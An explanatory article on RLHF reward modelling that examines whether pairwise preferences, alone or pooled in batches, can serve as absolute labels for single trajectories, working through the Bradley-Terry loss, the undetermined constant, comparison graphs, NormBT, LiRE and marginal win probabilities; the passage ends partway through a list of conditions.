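# Learning reward models from batched pairwise preferences: when a comparison can serve as an absolute label

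## What does a pairwise preference say about a single trajectory?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic recipe for language models into three steps. First, developers train a model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

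A reward model is a learned function that assigns a number to each trajectory, which is the behaviour being judged. In a control task, such as teaching a simulated robot to walk, a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. For a language model, it is the response to a prompt. The starting state or prompt is the trajectory's context.

The human judgements used to train a reward model are usually pairwise preferences, which record which of two trajectories is better. An absolute label, such as "good", "bad" or four out of five, applies to a single trajectory. Some training methods turn comparisons into absolute labels by treating the winner as good and the loser as bad, or by converting wins within a batch into a score. Whether this is valid depends on how much information a comparison gives about one trajectory, and on what the rest of the batch can add.

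### Why people compare rather than score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having people compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips. They chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found comparing easier in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. People took three to five seconds on average to answer.

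An earlier study outside machine learning had already found that people compare items more accurately than they score them. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Some workers typed a number for each item, while others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger value. The typed numbers were then converted into comparisons so that both groups could be measured the same way. Direct comparisons were faster and had a lower error rate in all seven tasks. The error rate was 6% for direct comparisons against 18% for converted scores when workers judged the areas of circles, and 17% against 46% for distances between cities. The gap was small for rating advertising taglines (29% against 31%), where no true answer existed and "error" meant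 disagreement between workers. These results suggest that people don't compare two items by privately scoring each and subtracting, since direct comparisons should then have been no more accurate than converted scores.

One reason may be that a scorer has to keep a scale in mind. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, cite psychological research in which that scale drifts over time and biases the scores. Preference datasets also contain signs of inconsistent scoring. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in one such dataset, PRISM, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar-prompt pairs it examined. Some of those differences may have been deliberate, since the prompts were not identical.

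A cleaner test uses the same judges and items for ratings and comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. The experts agreed more when they compared paintings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

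Comparisons are still noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that its labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 judgements after three days, without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. A model of such labels has to predict the probability that one response beats another, and that probability should grow with the gap in quality.

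### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns this into an equation. It assumes that every trajectory has a hidden reward, and that only the difference between two rewards affects the choice. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, write the chance of preferring A to B in context x in the standard form:

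$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a chance of one half. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices likely. For a winner w and a loser l, the loss is

$$L=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,w)-r(x,l)\big)$$

averaged over the comparisons in the dataset. This is ordinary binary classification. As the documentation of a widely used software library explains in imitation's *Preference Comparisons*, the difference in reward serves as the logit, the number that a classifier converts into a probability. In control tasks the reward of a trajectory is usually the sum of the rewards of its steps.

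Take the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", whose answer is 408. Response A is "407" and response B is "41". Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is σ(0.8), or about 69%. The loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37, if the labeller chooses A, and about 1.17 if the labeller chooses B. Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference in reward is very large. This lowers the predicted chance from 69% to 67%.

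When A wins, the gradient of the loss pushes A's reward up and B's reward down by the same amount, 0.31 for a step of size 1. If the two rewards could move freely, they would become 1.51 and 0.09, and their average would stay at 0.8. The predicted chance that A wins would rise to about 81%. In a neural network the two rewards share parameters, so their average can drift during training, but the label provides no evidence that it should be higher or lower.

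### The undetermined constant

Now add 100 to both rewards. A has 101.2 and B has 100.4, the difference is still 0.8, and the prediction and the loss are exactly what they were. Subtract 5 instead and both rewards become negative, again with no effect. In general

$$\big(r(x,A)+c\big)-\big(r(x,B)+c\big)=r(x,A)-r(x,B)$$

for any constant c, so no quantity of comparisons can reveal which c is correct. The comparisons do determine more than an order, since under the Bradley-Terry model a gap of 0.8 means a 69% chance of winning and a gap of 2 means 88%. They do not determine the zero point, the reward value that separates good from bad.

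Researchers therefore choose the zero point by convention. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to average zero because the position was "underdetermined by our learning problem". The InstructGPT team set the average reward of human-written demonstrations to zero. Bewley and colleagues fix either the lowest or the highest estimate at zero. The same preferences can therefore yield estimates that are all positive or all negative, so a positive reward is not evidence that the trajectory was good.

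The gap is wider when labellers compare only trajectories that share a context, which is the normal arrangement for language models. Add a second prompt to the example, a request to summarise an article. Responses C and D are both accurate summaries, but D is wordy and the labeller prefers C. Nobody compares a summary with an answer to the arithmetic question. Three different reward models then fit the labels equally well:

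| Trajectory | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: "407" (wrong, wins) | 1.2 | 6.2 | −3.8 |
| B: "41" (wrong, loses) | 0.4 | 5.4 | −4.6 |
| C: tight summary (accurate, wins) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| D: wordy summary (accurate, loses) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All three models give A a 69% chance of being preferred to B, and C an 88% chance of being preferred to D. But Model 2 scores both wrong answers above both accurate summaries, while Model 3 scores them below. Model 3 is the only one in which a score of zero separates the right responses from the wrong ones, and the labels provide no basis for choosing it over the other two.

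*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. It shows that equivalent functions produce identical preference probabilities and lead to the same optimal language model under the usual RLHF objective. Adding the same bonus to every response to a prompt does not change which response is best, so ordinary RLHF works without the missing constants. The constants matter when someone interprets one reward on its own or compares it with a reward from another prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its effect on later training, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute measure.

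The number of missing constants depends on the comparison graph, whose nodes are trajectories and whose links are the comparisons between them. The difference in reward between two trajectories is recoverable in principle only if a chain of comparisons connects them. The InstructGPT reward dataset had about 33,000 training prompts, so with comparisons only within prompts, learning a separate reward for every response would leave at least that many constants free. A neural network instead computes rewards from features that different prompts share, which ties the constants together to some extent. But *ResponseRank* (2025) cautions that the classical limits still apply in a looser form: rewards are meaningful only up to a shift, and only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

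In their control tasks, Christiano and colleagues could not reset the simulations to an arbitrary state, so the two clips in a pair generally began from different states. Such comparisons link different starting states and can leave a single unknown constant in the reward for the whole dataset. They also make a win harder to interpret, since a clip may look better because the robot started upright. Adding c to the reward at every step raises the total for a 50-step trajectory by 50c and for a 100-step trajectory by 100c, so the shift cancels only between trajectories of equal length.

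The response "407" won its comparison even though it is wrong. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, notes that in real datasets the chosen answer is often not correct in any global sense, and sometimes every answer is wrong. The label is still useful because "407" is closer to the correct answer than "41", and a model can learn from that. Similarly, the wordy summary lost its comparison even though it is sound.

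### What "batch" can mean

If a comparison leaves the zero point open, the other comparisons in the batch might supply it. The word "batch", however, has several meanings in this literature:

- A **minibatch** is the set of training examples that the optimiser uses for one parameter update. Its members are often unrelated prompts that random shuffling has brought together.
- A **labelling batch** is a set of comparisons that someone chooses or shows together when collecting labels. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) generates several questions at once so that the person need not wait for a fresh optimisation after each answer, at the price of asking more questions in total. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), the estimate of the reward changes only after all the answers in the batch are in. Commercial suppliers also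 deliver preference data in weekly batches, as Lambert describes.
- A **group** is several trajectories sampled for the same context and compared with one another. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.
- A **batch judged as a whole** receives one label for all its trajectories together. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let users set two collections of robot behaviours side by side and say which comes closer to what they want.

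These can overlap. The InstructGPT team put all the comparisons from one prompt in the same minibatch, so each minibatch contained several complete groups.

A judgement about a whole batch needs the most care, because it is easy to convert into claims about individual members. Kompatscher and colleagues describe an earlier tool, CLRVis, that turned a preference between collections of m and n items into all m × n pairs. With five items on each side, one judgement becomes 25 labels, even though the person may have disliked one item in the winning collection. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) draws a narrower inference. Each of its collections comes from a single setting of the reward weights, and the user's choice rules out some settings without labelling any one trajectory. Sometimes there is no individual preference to infer. In an example from *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*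 (2024), a language model has to produce random digits. A 3 is no better than a 5, but a well-mixed set of digits is better than a set of identical ones.

### Three versions of the claim

The idea that a batch of comparisons can yield absolute labels comes in three versions, which need different evidence.

- **(a)** A winner can be labelled good and a loser bad.
- **(b)** Any winner in a minibatch can be taken as better than any loser in it, including losers from other comparisons.
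- **(c)** The share of comparisons that a trajectory wins within a batch is its score.

Version (a) requires every pair to contain one good trajectory and one bad one. This is true by construction when someone pairs a correct answer to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, but it is false for both pairs in the table above.

Version (b) doesn't need a zero point, but its rewards must be comparable across contexts. If the arithmetic pair and the summary pair are in the same minibatch, version (b) adds two comparisons that no labeller made. It ranks C over B, which is reasonable, and A over D, which puts a wrong answer above an accurate summary. Even when every winner in a minibatch is better than every loser, the reward value that separates them need not be the boundary between good and bad, and it can change between minibatches.

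Version (c) replaces the single win with a count of wins, which gives finer distinctions and averages out some of the labellers' noise. A response's share of wins still depends on its opponents. If four responses to one prompt are each compared with the other three and the labels follow a strict order, their shares are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, whether all four responses are excellent or all four are useless.

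## Does batch size change what an ordinary pairwise reward model learns?

An ordinary pairwise reward model computes the Bradley-Terry loss for each comparison and averages it over the minibatch. A larger minibatch contains more winners and losers, but it doesn't give the scores a more absolute meaning because this loss never relates one comparison to another. Minibatch size changes how noisy each update is. What the model learns can also depend on which comparisons trainers choose and how they pack them into minibatches.

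### The gradient for one pair

Write d for the winner's reward minus the loser's. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(d), and its slope with respect to each reward is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_w}=-(1-\sigma(d)),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_l}=+(1-\sigma(d))$$

These are the equal and opposite pushes from the arithmetic example. Their size, 1 − σ(d), is the probability the model assigned to the outcome that didn't happen. It is 0.31 if the labeller prefers "407" and 0.69 if the labeller prefers "41". If the model had already assigned the winner a probability of 0.99, the push would be only 0.01.

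In a neural network, the chain rule turns these pushes into a gradient for the shared parameters θ:

$$\nabla_\theta L=-(1-\sigma(d))\,\big(\nabla_\theta r_w-\nabla_\theta r_l\big)$$

Anything that would raise both rewards equally cancels in the bracket. Suppose a simple reward model scores a response by adding its politeness and its closeness to the right answer, each multiplied by a weight. If both responses are equally polite and only the winner is close to the right answer, the comparison changes only the weight on closeness.

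### From one pair to a minibatch

Suppose the dataset has N comparisons, and let g₁ to g_N be their gradients at the current parameters. The gradient of the whole objective is their average, G. A minibatch of B random comparisons gives the estimate

$$\hat g_B=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}} g_i,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat g_B]=G\quad\text{for every } B$$

The equation on the right holds because each randomly drawn comparison has an expected gradient of G, and so does an average of several. For example, if a dataset's four comparisons have gradients of 0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.7 for one parameter, their average is 0.3. The six possible minibatches of two have averages of 0.3, 0.05, 0.45, 0.15, 0.55 and 0.3, which also average 0.3.

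Estimates from larger minibatches vary less around G. When the dataset is much larger than the minibatch, the standard deviation of the estimate is proportional to 1/√B, so increasing B from 16 to 256 comparisons cuts it to a quarter.

This argument holds only if each pair's gradient depends on nothing but that pair and the current parameters. It fails for losses that use an estimate computed from the batch, such as a baseline, or that pair items across contexts, because each term then depends on the other examples in the minibatch.

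Batch size can still affect a reward model's accuracy through the optimiser, even though the labels and the loss are the same. One pass through 80,000 comparisons takes about 313 updates at a batch size of 256 and 5,000 at a batch size of 16, so the two runs can stop at quite different points unless someone adjusts the learning rate. Some training techniques also act on the minibatch gradient after averaging, such as gradient clipping, which caps its size. With a cap of 0.4 in the four-comparison example, the average update is 0.225 for minibatches of one, 0.267 for minibatches of two and 0.3 for the full dataset.

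### No batch moves the constant

The last layer of a typical reward model multiplies a list of numbers h, the network's final representation of the prompt and response, by weights w and adds a constant b:

$$r=w\cdot h+b$$

Both rewards in a comparison contain b, so it cancels from their difference. The loss therefore has zero gradient with respect to b for every comparison, and so for minibatches of any size. Two training runs that differ only in the starting value of b make the same updates, and their scores always differ by that initial gap in b.

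Some training setups do change b. Weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every update, pulls b towards zero if the trainer applies it to b. In control tasks, b also changes when the two trajectories differ in length, because it then doesn't cancel. For a winner with T_w steps and a loser with T_l steps, the gradient of the loss with respect to b is −(1 − σ(d))(T_w − T_l), so b rises if people tend to prefer the longer trajectory. Its value then reflects a preference about length, which is a poor guide to whether any trajectory is good.

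### Isolated pairs and connected comparisons

The comparison graph shows how little a minibatch of unrelated pairs ties together. If B comparisons share no trajectories, the graph has 2B nodes and B links, and it falls into B separate pieces. Three minibatches with the same number of comparisons can have very different graphs:

| Contents of the minibatch | Trajectories | Comparisons | Separate pieces |
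|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 36 unrelated pairs | 72 | 36 | 36 |
| Six rankings of four responses | 24 | 36 | 6 |
| One ranking of nine responses | 9 | 36 | 1 |

If each trajectory's score could be adjusted independently, each unrelated pair would have its own undetermined constant, so doubling the number of these pairs would double the number of constants.

Learning depends on the graph of comparisons across the whole dataset, because the parameters carry over from one update to the next. Changing the batch size doesn't add or remove links in that graph. If one minibatch compares A with B and a later one compares B with C, all three are connected, just as they would be if both comparisons were in the same minibatch.

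A single label on an isolated pair doesn't determine the gap between the two scores, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The loss is 0.69 when the gap is 0, 0.13 when it is 2 and 0.007 when it is 5. If the two scores could be adjusted independently, they would drift apart for as long as training continued. Any sensible gap must come from something other than that label, such as the features that the network shares between pairs.

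#### How a shared network fills in for missing comparisons

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from different language models. It cites arena data with 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model, which is plenty for estimating a separate score for each one. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For 80,000 responses, that is roughly a million, ignoring constant factors, while a typical reward modelling dataset would have 40,000.

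A network can still learn from such data because it gives similar responses similar rewards. For example, suppose labellers see 1,000 separate pairs, each with a near miss on an arithmetic question and a wild guess, and prefer the near miss 690 times. Even if no response appears twice, a model that recognises the two kinds of answer can infer a reward gap of 0.8. This estimate depends on the disagreements, because if labellers had chosen the near miss every time, the data would show which kind of answer they preferred but set no upper limit on the gap.

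Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for neural networks. Their theorem assumes that:

- a known embedding turns each prompt and response into d numbers, and the true reward is a smooth function of those numbers;
- labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and few comparisons have preference probabilities close to 0 or 1;
- the reward model is a sparse network with bounded weights, using the standard ReLU activation, whose size grows suitably with the data;
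- training comes close to the lowest loss that such a network can reach.

Under these assumptions, the predicted preference probabilities converge to the true ones as n, the number of comparisons in the dataset, grows. The differences in reward also converge over a large part of the embedding space, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the network recovers the true reward up to an additive constant. Minibatch size doesn't appear in the theorem.

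The guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. Apart from logarithmic factors and the depth of the network, the bound on the error in the predicted probabilities shrinks like

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}}$$

where β measures the smoothness of the reward and α, between 0 and 1, measures how rare lopsided comparisons are. With α = β = 1, halving this quantity takes 4 times as much data for a two-dimensional embedding and 64 times as much for a ten-dimensional one. For 100 dimensions the factor is 2⁵¹, or about two quadrillion. Much smoother rewards would need less, but the theorem is better read as showing that recovery is possible than as a guide to how much data a real language model needs.

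The error in a reward gap also contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. This factor is 4 when both responses are equally likely to be preferred and about 100 when one is preferred 99% of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

The theorem bounds the average error over pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs, so the meaning of "up to an additive constant" depends on which pairs labellers compare. If they compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own unknown constant, and the guarantee covers only reward differences within a prompt. Learning differences between prompts requires comparisons across prompts, which the theorem permits, or a model that can't represent a separate constant for each prompt.

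#### Scoring trajectories first

Tree-structured reward learning relies on the comparison graph much more directly, because it gives every trajectory a score before using the trajectory's features. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) uses graded labels, such as an 84% chance that A is better than B. It converts each label into a gap between the two trajectories' scores using Thurstone's model, which resembles the Bradley-Terry model but uses the normal cumulative distribution function instead of the logistic function. An 84% chance becomes a gap of about 1.0, and 69% becomes about 0.5. Least squares then finds the scores whose gaps best fit these values.

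Suppose the labels put A above B by 1.0, B above C by 0.5, and A above C by 1.0. The first two labels imply that A is 1.5 above C, which conflicts with the third. Least squares gives A a score of 0.67, B −0.17 and C −0.50. The fitted gaps are 0.83, 0.33 and 1.17, so each differs from its label by a third of the 0.5 disagreement. This kind of consistency check requires comparisons that form a loop, so it isn't possible with isolated pairs.

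In matrix form, Bewley and Lecue write the estimated scores as

$$\tilde\mu=(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top\Phi^{-1}(y)$$

Here y contains the labels, Φ⁻¹ converts them into gaps, and each row of A has a 1 for one trajectory in a comparison and a −1 for the other. Every row sums to zero, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the gaps unchanged. AᵀA therefore has no ordinary inverse, and calculating the scores requires an extra convention for each connected piece of the graph, such as making its scores average zero.

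The algorithm then divides states and actions into regions using a tree of yes-or-no rules, such as whether speed exceeds a threshold. A region's reward is the average score per step of the trajectories that visited it, weighted by the time they spent there. Adding c to the score of every T-step trajectory raises every region's reward by c/T, so the sign of a region's reward also depends on convention.

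Bewley and colleagues later replaced the least-squares step with a Bradley-Terry fit. They fix one end of the scale and set the standard deviation of the scores to the average trajectory length. Whenever the agent produces a new trajectory, a person compares it with a fixed number of randomly chosen earlier ones, which keeps the comparison graph connected. Using several earlier trajectories instead of one also creates loops in the graph, which can average out labelling errors. Increasing the size of this labelling batch therefore adds evidence, while increasing the size of a minibatch does not.

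#### Building a ranked list

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) also connects the comparisons, using ordinary answers of "better", "worse" or "equal". Its method, LiRE, keeps a ranked list of short trajectories from control tasks. A person compares each new trajectory with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on until its place is clear. LiRE then derives a label for every pair in the list and trains the reward model on all of these pairs.

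Ranking 100 trajectories this way takes at most 573 answers and yields 4,950 labelled pairs. If each answer instead compared a separate pair, 573 answers would cover 1,146 trajectories but yield only 573 labels. Longer lists need more answers for each insertion, so Choi and colleagues also cap the number of answers per list and build several shorter lists. This increases the variety of trajectories and splits the comparison graph into one piece per list.

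The extra labels are meant to reveal how strongly people prefer one trajectory to another. Suppose a ranks below b, and b below c. If all three start with the same score, each of the three derived comparisons pushes the winner's score up by 0.5 and the loser's down by 0.5. The score of c rises by 1, b stays the same, and a falls by 1, so the gap between c and a is twice the gap between c and b. This spacing comes from the ranks, and it would be the same if b were almost as good as c. If the scores could vary independently, they would keep spreading apart with further training, because all the labels agree with one another.

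One wrong answer can also produce several wrong labels. For example, a new trajectory may be better than all 15 in a list ranked from worst to best. If the person wrongly says that it is worse than the eighth and answers correctly after that, it is placed between the seventh and the eighth, and its labels against the top eight are all wrong. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may not form a consistent order, but report that LiRE copes with noisy feedback and real human labels.

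They argue that a reward model can't learn the strength of preferences from independently sampled pairs, because each trajectory is compared with only one other. This is right if each trajectory has its own independent score. But the theorem by Sun and colleagues shows that a network can learn preference strength from such pairs if labels are noisy in the right way and similar trajectories have similar features. A ranked list should help most when people answer consistently, since consistent answers to isolated pairs don't show how strongly one trajectory is preferred.

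Choi and colleagues report that LiRE outperformed earlier methods on most tasks in a new dataset of simulated control problems. They built the dataset because agents can do well on a popular older benchmark even when trained on wrong rewards. LiRE also changes the formula for preference probabilities by keeping all rewards positive and setting the chance that one trajectory beats another to its share of their combined reward. Rewards of 2 and 1 then give the first trajectory a two-thirds chance of winning, as do rewards of 200 and 100. Adding a constant to every reward now changes the prediction, but the scale is still arbitrary because multiplying every reward by the same positive number has no effect. Zero can't separate good trajectories from bad ones because every reward is positive.

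### Why the contents of a minibatch matter

Training on connected comparisons can make a reward model overfit, meaning that it fits the training responses at the expense of new ones. The InstructGPT team found this in 2022 when it shuffled such comparisons into one dataset. In a ranking of nine responses, each response takes part in eight comparisons, so after shuffling it could contribute to as many as eight separate updates in a single pass through the data. The team therefore kept each prompt's comparisons together as a single batch element. This also takes less compute, because the network processes nine responses once instead of processing two responses for each of 36 comparisons.

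Comparisons from the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so 36 of them give a noisier gradient than 36 from different prompts. If their gradients had an average correlation of 0.2, they would reduce the noise only as much as 4.5 independent comparisons. Grouping by prompt can also change the objective by changing how much weight each prompt gets. In a shuffled dataset, a prompt with nine ranked responses has six times the weight of a prompt with four, because it supplies 36 comparisons instead of six. Averaging within each prompt first gives the two prompts equal weight.

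*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar arrangement for a Chinese-language reward model. The machine-labelled part of the dataset has 27,861 prompts, with about 5.3 responses each, and 332,370 comparisons. Processing every comparison separately would run the network about 665,000 times, compared with about 147,000 times if it processes each response once. The training program puts all the responses to a prompt in the same minibatch if they fit, and moves any excess to later minibatches. No response appears in more than one minibatch, which Wen and colleagues expect to reduce overfitting.

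Splitting a prompt's responses across minibatches loses some comparisons. If a minibatch has room for only three of a prompt's five responses, the other two go into the next one. Of the ten possible comparisons, three remain in the first minibatch and one in the second, and the six between the two groups are lost. In this case, minibatch capacity changes what the model learns from, because it determines which comparisons are kept.

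Wen and colleagues report strong results for the finished model, but their ablation study varies how they labelled and filtered the data, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of this packing rule. Their loss also includes the square of each reward, which does move the constant b by pulling rewards towards zero whether the responses are good or bad.

### When dissimilar pairs dominate

Even with a well-shuffled dataset, some comparisons have far more influence than others. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, trace this to the gradient for a single pair. For the weights w in the last layer, the size of the gradient is

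$$\lVert\nabla_w L\rVert=(1-\sigma(d))\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert$$

The first factor is the prediction error, and the second is the distance between the network's final representations of the two responses. If two comparisons both have a prediction error of 0.31 but have distances of 1 and 10, their gradients are 0.31 and 3.1. Under a smoothness assumption, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gradient for the rest of the network, which also grows with this distance. When they grouped comparisons with nearly equal prediction errors, the measured gradients rose with distance within each group.

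The distance between two responses is a poor measure of how much their difference matters. The network represents a refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request very differently. But one of the paper's examples compares two nearly identical programs for finding the largest prime factor of a number. One checks whether each divisor is prime, while a single wrong letter makes the other check whether the original number is prime. On RewardBench, a collection of comparisons for testing reward models, the reasoning category had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients.

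A larger minibatch doesn't correct this imbalance. It gives a more precise estimate of an average in which dissimilar pairs already have too much influence. The correction that Xie and colleagues propose, NormBT, multiplies the loss for each comparison by

$$\tilde w=\frac{\mu}{\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert+\epsilon}$$

where μ is a running average of the distances in recent minibatches and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If μ is 5, the pairs with distances of 1 and 10 get weights of 5 and 0.5, and their gradients in the last layer both become 1.55. The running average rescales every comparison in a minibatch equally, so it affects the size of the update and not the balance between pairs. Rewards still enter the loss only as differences, and NormBT leaves the zero point as open as before.

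Xie and colleagues trained two small language models as reward models on two datasets of 80,000 comparisons. RewardBench measures the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score:

| Model and training data | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, standard loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
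| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

The gains are concentrated in reasoning, as the explanation predicts. Some scores fell elsewhere, such as accuracy on ordinary chat, which dropped from 86.0 to 83.8 for the Llama model trained on Skywork. In a smaller test with five random seeds, the average gain was 1.46 points (±0.61) and the gain on reasoning was 5.16 points (±2.13). NormBT also chose better responses in best-of-N sampling, as judged by a larger reward model.

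Without the running average, the Gemma model's average on Unified-Feedback fell to 67.8, well below its average with the standard loss. Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, which discourages extreme rewards across a minibatch, reached 74.4 on reasoning in the same setting. Two responses may also be close together when they are near-duplicates and the label is mostly noise. Xie and colleagues warn that NormBT could amplify such labels, although their curated datasets probably contain few of them.

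All these models used a batch size of 256, so the gains show the effect of reweighting comparisons and provide no evidence about batch size. Testing batch size alone would require fixing the comparisons and the number of passes, retuning the learning rate for each size, and repeating every run with several seeds. Even with five seeds, the uncertainty on reasoning was about two points, so a modest effect would probably be easy to miss.

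## When does winning a comparison show that a trajectory is good?

A win is evidence that a trajectory is good when its opponent was drawn at random from a fixed population, because better trajectories then win more often. If someone chose the opponent based on the trajectory, or if different trajectories face different populations, a win may be uninformative or even misleading.

### The marginal win probability

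Sun and colleagues propose splitting each comparison into two training examples, the winner labeled "win" and the loser labeled "loss". An ordinary classifier then learns to predict the label from a single trajectory, with no information about the opponent, and its output serves as the reward.

Suppose a trajectory wins a share p of its comparisons, and the classifier gives it a winning chance of q. The average loss on its examples is

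$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when q = p. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the output is therefore the trajectory's chance of beating a random opponent from the population it faces. This is its marginal win probability, also known as its Borda score.

If the trajectory has reward r, its opponents' rewards R come from a fixed population, and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, then

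$$m(r)=\mathbb{E}_R\big[\sigma(r-R)\big]$$

Increasing a trajectory's reward r increases its chance of beating each possible opponent, so it also increases the average of those chances. If two trajectories face the same population of opponents, the one with the higher reward therefore has the higher marginal win probability. This holds whenever the probability of winning increases with the reward gap, whether or not the function is logistic.

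The result applies only to the order of trajectories. A trajectory's marginal win probability depends on its opponents, so a value of 0.85 would stay the same if every reward, including the trajectory's own, fell by 10.

### Four trajectories and two ways to pair them

Take four trajectories with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. The trajectory worth 1 beats the others with probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12, so against a random one of the three it wins 37% of the time. The table compares this kind of pairing with one in which the same two pairs meet every time:

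| Reward | Chance of winning against a random other trajectory | Chance of winning in the fixed pairs (0, 1) and (2, 3) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Comparisons against random opponents rank the trajectories correctly. With fixed pairs, the trajectory worth 1 wins 73% of the time and the one worth 2 wins 27%, so a classifier trained on these labels ranks them in the wrong order. More labels on the same pairs would only make the classifier more confident in that order.

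The pairing also determines how much we can learn from one win. Suppose someone picks one of the four at random and sees it win once. If its opponent was also picked at random, it has a 74% chance of being one of the better two. With fixed pairs, the chance is 50%, the same as before the comparison, because each pair always produces one winner.

The Bradley-Terry loss avoids this mistake because it accounts for the opponent. With enough labels on the fixed pairs, it would learn a gap of 1 within each pair and nothing about how the pairs relate. The classifier learns a wrong relation between the pairs, even though the labels contain no evidence about it.

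### How win probabilities relate to Bradley-Terry rewards

To compare the classifier's output with a Bradley-Terry reward, convert it to a logit, s = log(m/(1 − m)). Sun and colleagues relate the two using Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Write u for e^r, so that trajectory i beats trajectory j with probability u_i/(u_i + u_j). Let ū be the average of u_j over the population of opponents. The probability is a convex function of u_j, so

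$$m_i\ \ge\ \frac{u_i}{u_i+\bar u}$$

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

$$s_i\ \ge\ r_i-\log\bar u$$

The last term depends only on the population, so it is the same for every trajectory, and the logit is at least the Bradley-Terry reward minus a constant. Applying the same argument to the chance of losing gives an upper bound, s_i ≤ r_i + log E[e^(−r_j)].

These limits alone don't establish the order. Suppose we draw each opponent uniformly from the four example trajectories, so a trajectory can meet a copy of itself. The logit of a trajectory with reward r must then lie between r − 2.05 and r − 0.95. This range is 1.1 wide and neighbouring rewards differ by 1, so the ranges for neighbouring trajectories overlap. The order follows instead from the earlier argument that m rises with r.

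In this version of the example, the win probabilities are 0.23, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.77. The gaps between their logits are 0.80, 0.77 and 0.80, although the true gaps are all 1. Averaging over varied opponents compresses the scale, so the difference between two trajectories' logits doesn't estimate how often one would beat the other.

### What has to be true

The order of the marginal win probabilities matches the order of the rewards under four conditions:

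- Opponents are random, so the choice of opponent doesn't depend on the trajectory.
- All the trajectories that someone wants to rank face the same population of opponents.
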